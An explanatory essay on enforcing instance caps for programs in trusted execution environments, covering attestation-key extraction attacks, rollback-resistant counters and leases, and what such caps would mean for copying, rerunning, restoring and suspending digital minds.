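| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | On Intel, the key that certifies a machine's quote-signing keys; on AMD, a signing key inside a confidential virtual machine |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* attributes the first attack to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, who built their equipment from second-hand electronics. They extracted the key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. They then used a forged quote to join a test version of the Secret Network and received the secret seed that the network gives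 to genuine enclaves.

Chuang and colleagues at the same universities followed with TEE.fail, in which they attacked Intel server processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. The researchers took the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign reports for unprotected programs. They also passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own, so a program for chatting with a language model could run unprotected and still pass its checks.

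TEE.fail did not extract AMD's key for signing attestation reports. However, the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on extracting that key's root seed from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. According to the paper's title, the attack uses only software.

### One stolen key against a cap of three

An owner who tampers with one machine can falsify what that machine does. With the machine's attestation key, the owner can also use any computer to forge attestations for enclaves that do not exist, with any measurement.

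Suppose a service limits a program to three instances. The owner forges a quote that contains the right measurement and a public key whose private half the owner holds. The quote passes the service's checks, so the service encrypts the program's secret with that public key and records one new instance. The owner decrypts the secret on an ordinary computer, removes the code that checks the lease, and starts a thousand copies of the program, which the service still counts as one.

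Intel's current quotes identify the processor they come from, so a service could accept each processor only once. This would stop the owner from using one stolen key to fill a group of helper machines. The cap would still fail, because a single admission is enough to obtain the secret. Until somebody revokes it, the stolen key also works against every other program whose provider trusts that processor.

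Revocation depends on someone noticing the theft. A bot set up for TEE.fail produced false quotes, and in November 2025 Intel's SGX and TDX services team announced that it had updated its revocation lists to block them. Verifiers using an older list will still accept the bot's quotes. A thief who wanted to exceed a cap would have no reason to advertise the key. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could steal a key months or years before a customer installs the machine, for example from a second-hand processor. Revoking the key later does not take back secrets the thief has already received.

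### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope. Intel states that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for this reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the memory encryption in current processors with an update. However, the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* says that TDX protects virtual machines "from the host and physical attacks".

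The integrity mode that Intel described in its revised paper of April 2026 does not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because it detects changes to memory and these attacks only read it. AMD's exclusion of physical attacks does not cover the reported attack on EPYC Milan, which works through software.

Since the manufacturers exclude physical attacks, someone else must keep attackers away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only processors in places they know to be secure. Several blockchain projects are starting to adopt this approach. Intel has also published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for it were not yet available when the Ritual engineer wrote.

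An operator's signature is useful for enforcing the cap on a customer who rents machines, because the operator's guards keep that customer away from the memory, but it is of little use for enforcing the cap on the operator. For that, an outside inspector would have to vouch for each machine and make sure that nobody opened it afterwards. The Proof of Cloud project already uses human witnesses to confirm who controls a machine, but they have to check every processor individually, and the project has not yet deployed its planned continuous monitoring.

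### Which records survive one bad machine

The table shows which of the earlier designs still keep a correct record when an attacker targets a single machine.

| Record | The owner rewinds the machine's memory | The owner learns the machine's keys |
|---|---|---|
| A counter used by one machine alone | Can fail | Fails |
| ROTE, sized for *f* = 1 | Survives | Survives |
| TEE-Rex | Can fail, because there is no restart to detect | Can fail |
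| Nimble with three endorsers | Can fail | Can fail |
| SVR3, with servers in three clouds | Survives | One cloud's limit fails, but the other two still hold |

ROTE's quorums already tolerate *f* members that give false answers. TEE-Rex and the restart-rollback model of Dinis and colleagues assume that a rollback always follows a restart. Memory replay breaks that assumption because the rewound machine runs no start-up code and treats its old data as current.

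Nimble is vulnerable to a host that can rewind one endorser's memory. Suppose endorsers $e_1$ and $e_2$ have signed the entry at position 42, while $e_3$ has missed it and is still at 41. If the host rewinds the memory of $e_1$ to position 41, then $e_1$ and $e_3$ can together sign a valid receipt that gives 41 as the latest position. Five endorsers would not solve this, because two majorities may still share only one member. With four endorsers and three required signatures, any two quorums would share at least two members, so at least one of those would be honest if the host had rewound only one endorser.

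These limits help only if different owners control the machines. A company that owns the whole group can open every machine's case and exceed any *f* the designers planned for.

### When the secret leaks

Adding machines makes a record safer but puts a shared secret at greater risk, as the Ritual engineer observes. Suppose that each machine has a 1 percent chance of falling to a physical attack, independently of the others. A group of four that tolerates one bad member loses its record only if at least two fall, which has a probability of about 0.06 percent. If a hundred machines run instances that all hold the same secret, the probability that at least one leaks it is

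$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated such a leak on the Secret Network, where all the computers that maintain the ledger share one master key. They extracted a private key from one computer's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to steal an attestation key.

No quorum or lease can restore the cap after such a leak. Multi-party computation can help prevent one by splitting the secret into shares held by several machines, which compute the result together without any one of them ever holding the whole secret. If each of three owners has one share and the program needs all three, an attacker must break into all three machines to run a copy alone. The Ritual engineer warns that this makes programs slower and adds network traffic, and the overhead grows with the distance between the machines.

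## What an instance cap would count if the program were a mind

A duplicate of a bank's program does no harm until it makes a payment, but if the program were a mind, running the duplicate could matter even if it sent nothing outside the machine. Writers on digital minds, meaning programs that are conscious or have some other claim to moral concern, give several reasons for limiting copying, which require different kinds of count.

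### Why some writers want limits on copying

Software can be copied quickly and exactly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that this could compress centuries of population growth into a fraction of a human lifetime. Suppose a state pays each of ten million residents $1,000 a month. If copying raised the number of claimants to a billion, each would get $10 a month from the same budget. A human could not live on that, though a digital mind might, because its hardware could cost far less than food and housing.

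Elections have the same weakness. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) expect that artificial persons could split into any number of identical duplicates and merge them again. An electorate could then grow just before an election and shrink just after it.

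*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers copies as workers. Its example is an upload, a computer model of a particular person's brain, who practises contract law. If even a few such lawyers agree to make a copy whenever the copy could earn a living, they will keep copying until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them accepts. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends this to a whole economy of brain emulations, or ems. Most are temporary copies that end after a short task, and nearly all wages fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware.

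The minds themselves may also want limits, because a thief can copy a mind. Hanson warns that pirates who steal one copy of an upload might make millions of copies and torture them into slave labour in hidden places. Bostrom and Shulman compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also fear that firms and states, which lack a parent's sympathies, would create minds whose lives go badly.

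### The case against a cap

A cap prevents the creation of copies who would have been glad to exist. The lawyer in Hanson's example makes a copy only if she expects its life to be worth living, and the copy starts out with her values. Hanson argues that an upload who makes many poor copies prefers them to one rich self, much as parents accept the expense of children. Shulman and Bostrom concede that such restrictions would infringe reproductive liberty if a state applied them to humans. They add that, under many moral views, a future full of good digital lives would be immensely attractive.

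Hanson would rather tax copies than forbid them. He expects copying to raise total wealth, so a state could compensate the people whose wages fall. A ban in one country would only move the copying elsewhere, and even a world government might miss copying hidden by encryption. In a later book, he adds that limiting copies worldwide would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

Hanson's own prediction weakens the argument from the copies' wishes. He expects copying to select the minds that will work for the least, so their willingness to multiply is poor evidence that their lives go well. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented. The argument from wealth assumes that most people own a share of the firms that lend to uploads, or that governments find and pay those who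 lose out. Hanson admits that governments have often failed to do this.

Shulman and Bostrom answer the objection from liberty by imagining humans with the same ability. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably ration births with permits or require parents to post a bond for each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, the creator might have to share one vote with all the duplicates, so that a person with 99 duplicates would hold a hundredth of a vote, as would each duplicate. This comparison supports limits on what copies can claim from the public more clearly than it supports a cap, since under bonds and shared votes anyone who can pay may still make copies.

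### Limits on votes and limits on running

These writers discuss copying in general, not enclaves, counters or leases, so we can only infer what their aims would require of those mechanisms.

To allocate votes or income among minds, a state needs only a register. It can give each registered mind a ballot and ignore the rest, as the replicas in Pallas and Aegis ignore votes from an enclave they have not admitted. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes such a legal register for AI agents. The register would state how many copies an agent may make, for what purpose and on which hosts, and a technical interlock would block the relay of dealings for an unregistered copy. The scheme would hinder such a copy mainly where a bank, an airline or another business refused to deal with it.

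A thief can avoid all such dealings by keeping a stolen mind at work in private. Stopping the thief requires a limit on how many copies run, whether or not they send anything out.

An instance cap would count enclaves, and one enclave may host several minds or none. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) allows that a language model could host several minds of different kinds. The choice of unit is also disputed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) identifies agents by coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, so seventeen instances of one model might be a single agent. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, which fits an instance cap much better.

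### Copies that think between checks

A Nimble ledger or a counter raised at start-up can stop a duplicate from making a second payment, but the duplicate keeps computing, and some lease systems check only once a second. The extra computation only wastes electricity if the program is a database, but if the program were a mind, it is what the cap would forbid.

How much a mind can experience between checks depends on its speed. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, and perhaps millions. At a thousand times human speed, one second contains about 17 minutes of experience, and at a million times nearly 12 days. An outdated instance that spends a week on a task before its next check would live through 19 years at the lower speed.

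A host could also save up these intervals. Suppose a service has three slots and ten-second leases, and can reissue each slot 11.2 seconds after granting its lease. The host freezes each instance just before its lease ends and requests a replacement. After a day it has about 23,000 frozen instances with the secret in memory. If the instances check their leases once a second but not on waking, a host with enough processors can wake them all at once and run about 23,000 minds for up to a second, despite the cap of three.

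Timing the lease checks by steps would work better than timing them by seconds. The program would check its lease whenever it resumed after an interruption, and again after a fixed number of steps, perhaps equal to a tenth of a second of experience. The checks would come closer together on faster hardware. If the program failed to notice an interruption, the host would gain at most that tenth of a second from each instance. The service would also have to encrypt the mind's saved state with a key that it gives only to admitted instances, so that other duplicates could not run at all.

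Enclaves also make an abused mind harder to find. Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to monitor any hardware that can house minds, including private computers. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector, which would report any crime it finds and then discard its memories of the inspection. But the host of an enclave cannot let an inspector in, because the host cannot see inside either. The program's author would have to build access for inspectors into the measured code.

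Some hidden thinking might be legitimate. Hanson describes two temporary copies inside a "safe" that returns only one bit, so that one em can convince another without revealing a secret. Anyone who counted minds by their outputs would have almost no evidence that either copy had existed.

### One snapshot, a hundred runs

Under a cap of one instance, a host can still run a saved mind for an hour, stop it, and restart it from the same file, a hundred times in a row. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. On that view, the hundred successive runs produce as much experience as a hundred copies running at the same time for an hour. Hanson foresees, but does not endorse, that someone could use such reruns to try to reshape an upload's values with simulated drugs or even torture, starting each trial from the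 same state.

A counter that rises only when the program saves does not prevent this, because the host can stop each run before the first save. Raising the counter at every start can help, but the result depends on what the program saves at that moment. In the table, the host's file and the counter are both at 41, and the host tries to run the same memories a hundred times.

| What the program does at start-up | Runs the host gets | Counter afterwards | After an honest crash before the next save |
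|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the counter but does not raise it | 100 | 41 | The mind can resume |
| Raises the counter and reseals the old memories with the new number | 100 | 141 | The mind can resume |
| Raises the counter and saves nothing until the mind has new memories | 1 | 42 | The mind cannot resume |

If the program reseals the old memories, the host can use file 41 only once, but it then receives file 42 with the same content, then file 43, and so on. The counter doesn't prevent any of these runs, but an inspector could see that it rose by a hundred while the mind learned nothing new.

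A program could instead count how many times it has started from each saved state and refuse to start again after, say, five. The host would then get at most five runs from each state, and the mind could survive four crashes in a row before its next save.

After a crash, Memoir can replay the last request exactly. This is harmless for a bank, but if Bostrom and Shulman are right, a mind would have the experience again with each replay. A host could make it repeat a terrible hour indefinitely without leaving any trace in its memories or in the protected hash. Someone who thinks an exact repetition adds no experience would see no harm in this, so the choice of a crash-recovery method depends partly on a disputed question about consciousness.

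### A wrong count or a lost mind

An accidental crash between raising the counter and saving the file leaves the same evidence as a rollback. If the program refuses to restart whenever it finds that evidence, the count stays correct, but a crash may end a life. Always restarting would protect the life but let the host get extra runs by staging crashes.

The number of minds that a strict rule would lock out depends on how often they save. Suppose there are *N* minds, each on a machine that loses power once a year at a random moment. If *w* is the time between raising the counter and completing the save, and *T* is the time between saves, the expected number of minds locked out each year is

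$$N \times \frac{w}{T}$$

The table assumes a million minds and a *w* of 10 milliseconds.

| Speed of the minds | Time between saves | Minds locked out per year | Average experience lost in other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 hour | 3 | 30 minutes |
| Human speed | 5 minutes | 33 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,000 times human speed | 0.3 seconds | 33,000 | 2.5 minutes, as the mind experiences them |

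Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. An em running at a thousand times human speed would then save a copy every 0.3 seconds of real time. If every save used the counter, a strict rule would lock out one in thirty of these fast ems each year.

Hanson expects uploads to evolve a relaxed attitude to the end of a copy, which loses only the experience since the last copying, like forgetting a party after drinking too much. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his later book, quotes the qualification that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is a small loss, but erasing every copy might be a great one. A cap of one makes losing every copy more likely, because no other instance is running and the program rejects its own older backups.

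Systems like Rollbaccine, which copy the disk to a second protected machine, could avoid many lockouts by supplying the latest state after a crash. But the backup machine would hold everything needed to run a second copy of the mind, so the lease service would have to control that machine's key too.

A lockout also need not be final, because the file is still on the disk and an authority outside the machine could permit a restart. The mind is lost only if nobody has that authority or if somebody deletes the file.

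### Who may restore a backup

Restoring a mind from a backup is technically a rollback, and the mind loses the memories it formed after the backup. No one can tell from the file whether the restoration is a rescue or an assault, so someone has to authorise it. Rebound's method of putting old content into a new, higher-numbered state would record that decision, but the mind's owner, its doctor and a court might all claim the right to make it.

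A mind cannot say whether it wants to be restored while it is down, so it would have to leave instructions beforehand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that digital people might have a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. Backups make such a ban hard to enforce. If a mind objects on Tuesday, Monday's backup contains no objection, and a mind restored from it would honestly deny having objected. The objection has to be in a record that the host cannot roll back, such as a ledger, and the authority has to check that record before every restoration.

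A strict cap would also obstruct some protective uses of backups. Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it after observing their effects. Under a cap of one, the earlier self could run alongside the current one only if the lease service granted a second slot. Someone would also have to decide what happens to the earlier self after its verdict.

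### The power to suspend every copy

The operator of a lease service can stop every instance by not renewing the leases. With ten-second leases, all the minds that depend on the service stop within about 11 seconds of their last renewal. The effect is the same whether the cause is a court order, extortion or a power cut.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that US law could permit a mandatory off-switch even for AI systems that counted as persons. Suspending a system while preserving its weights and state would restrict its liberty, as quarantine restricts a human's, and would require due process. Permanently deleting it would threaten its right to go on existing and would be much harder to justify legally.

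When a lease ends, the mind's state is preserved only if the mind saves it before the runtime shuts down the enclave and the host keeps the file. The lease service also controls the key to that file, so the suspension becomes a deletion if the operator destroys the only copy of the key.

Dividing the service among several operators reduces the power of each, but a rule that protects the count can endanger the minds. Suppose there are *n* operators, and every admission or renewal needs signatures from *t* of them. Any *n* − *t* + 1 operators can suspend everyone by refusing to sign. By the overlap rule for quorums, 2*t* − *n* dishonest operators can sign the same slot over to two instances and exceed the cap. For five operators, this gives:

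| Signatures required | Dishonest operators needed to exceed the cap | Operators needed to suspend everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Longer leases would give the minds time to appeal. With a 30-day lease, an operator who stopped renewals could not stop every mind at once, and some would have nearly a month left. But a mind whose machine was destroyed might have to wait up to a month for its slot to become free.

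*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) projects between millions and tens of billions of digital minds. Ten billion minds on ten-second leases would need at least a billion renewals a second, about 100,000 times what ReplicaTEE's store handled. Many separate services would have to share that load, and each could suspend the minds it served. Longer leases would reduce the load.

### Copies made before enrolment

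A lease service never counts an unencrypted copy made before the owner enrolled the mind, because that copy runs without the service's key. Hanson's pirates could create their millions of slaves from one such file while the official record listed a single instance.

Enrolling a mind at its creation would close part of this gap. A developer could train an AI system inside an enclave whose code exports only encrypted data. Attestation would show that the system came from that code, so no unencrypted copy should have left the enclave unless somebody broke the hardware's security. An uploaded human mind begins as a brain scan, so the scanner would need the same protection.

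However, someone may be able to recreate a mind without copying it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving the final states of the most advanced AI systems so that later generations can revive them. Where that costs too much, they suggest keeping enough to reconstruct each state exactly, such as the pre-trained model, the training data, the random seeds and the users' keystrokes. Anyone with all of these could rebuild the mind on an ordinary computer, where it would not be counted. To prevent this, the enclave would have to choose some of the random seeds itself and encrypt them with the service's key. Later generations could then revive the mind only with the consent of whoever held that key.
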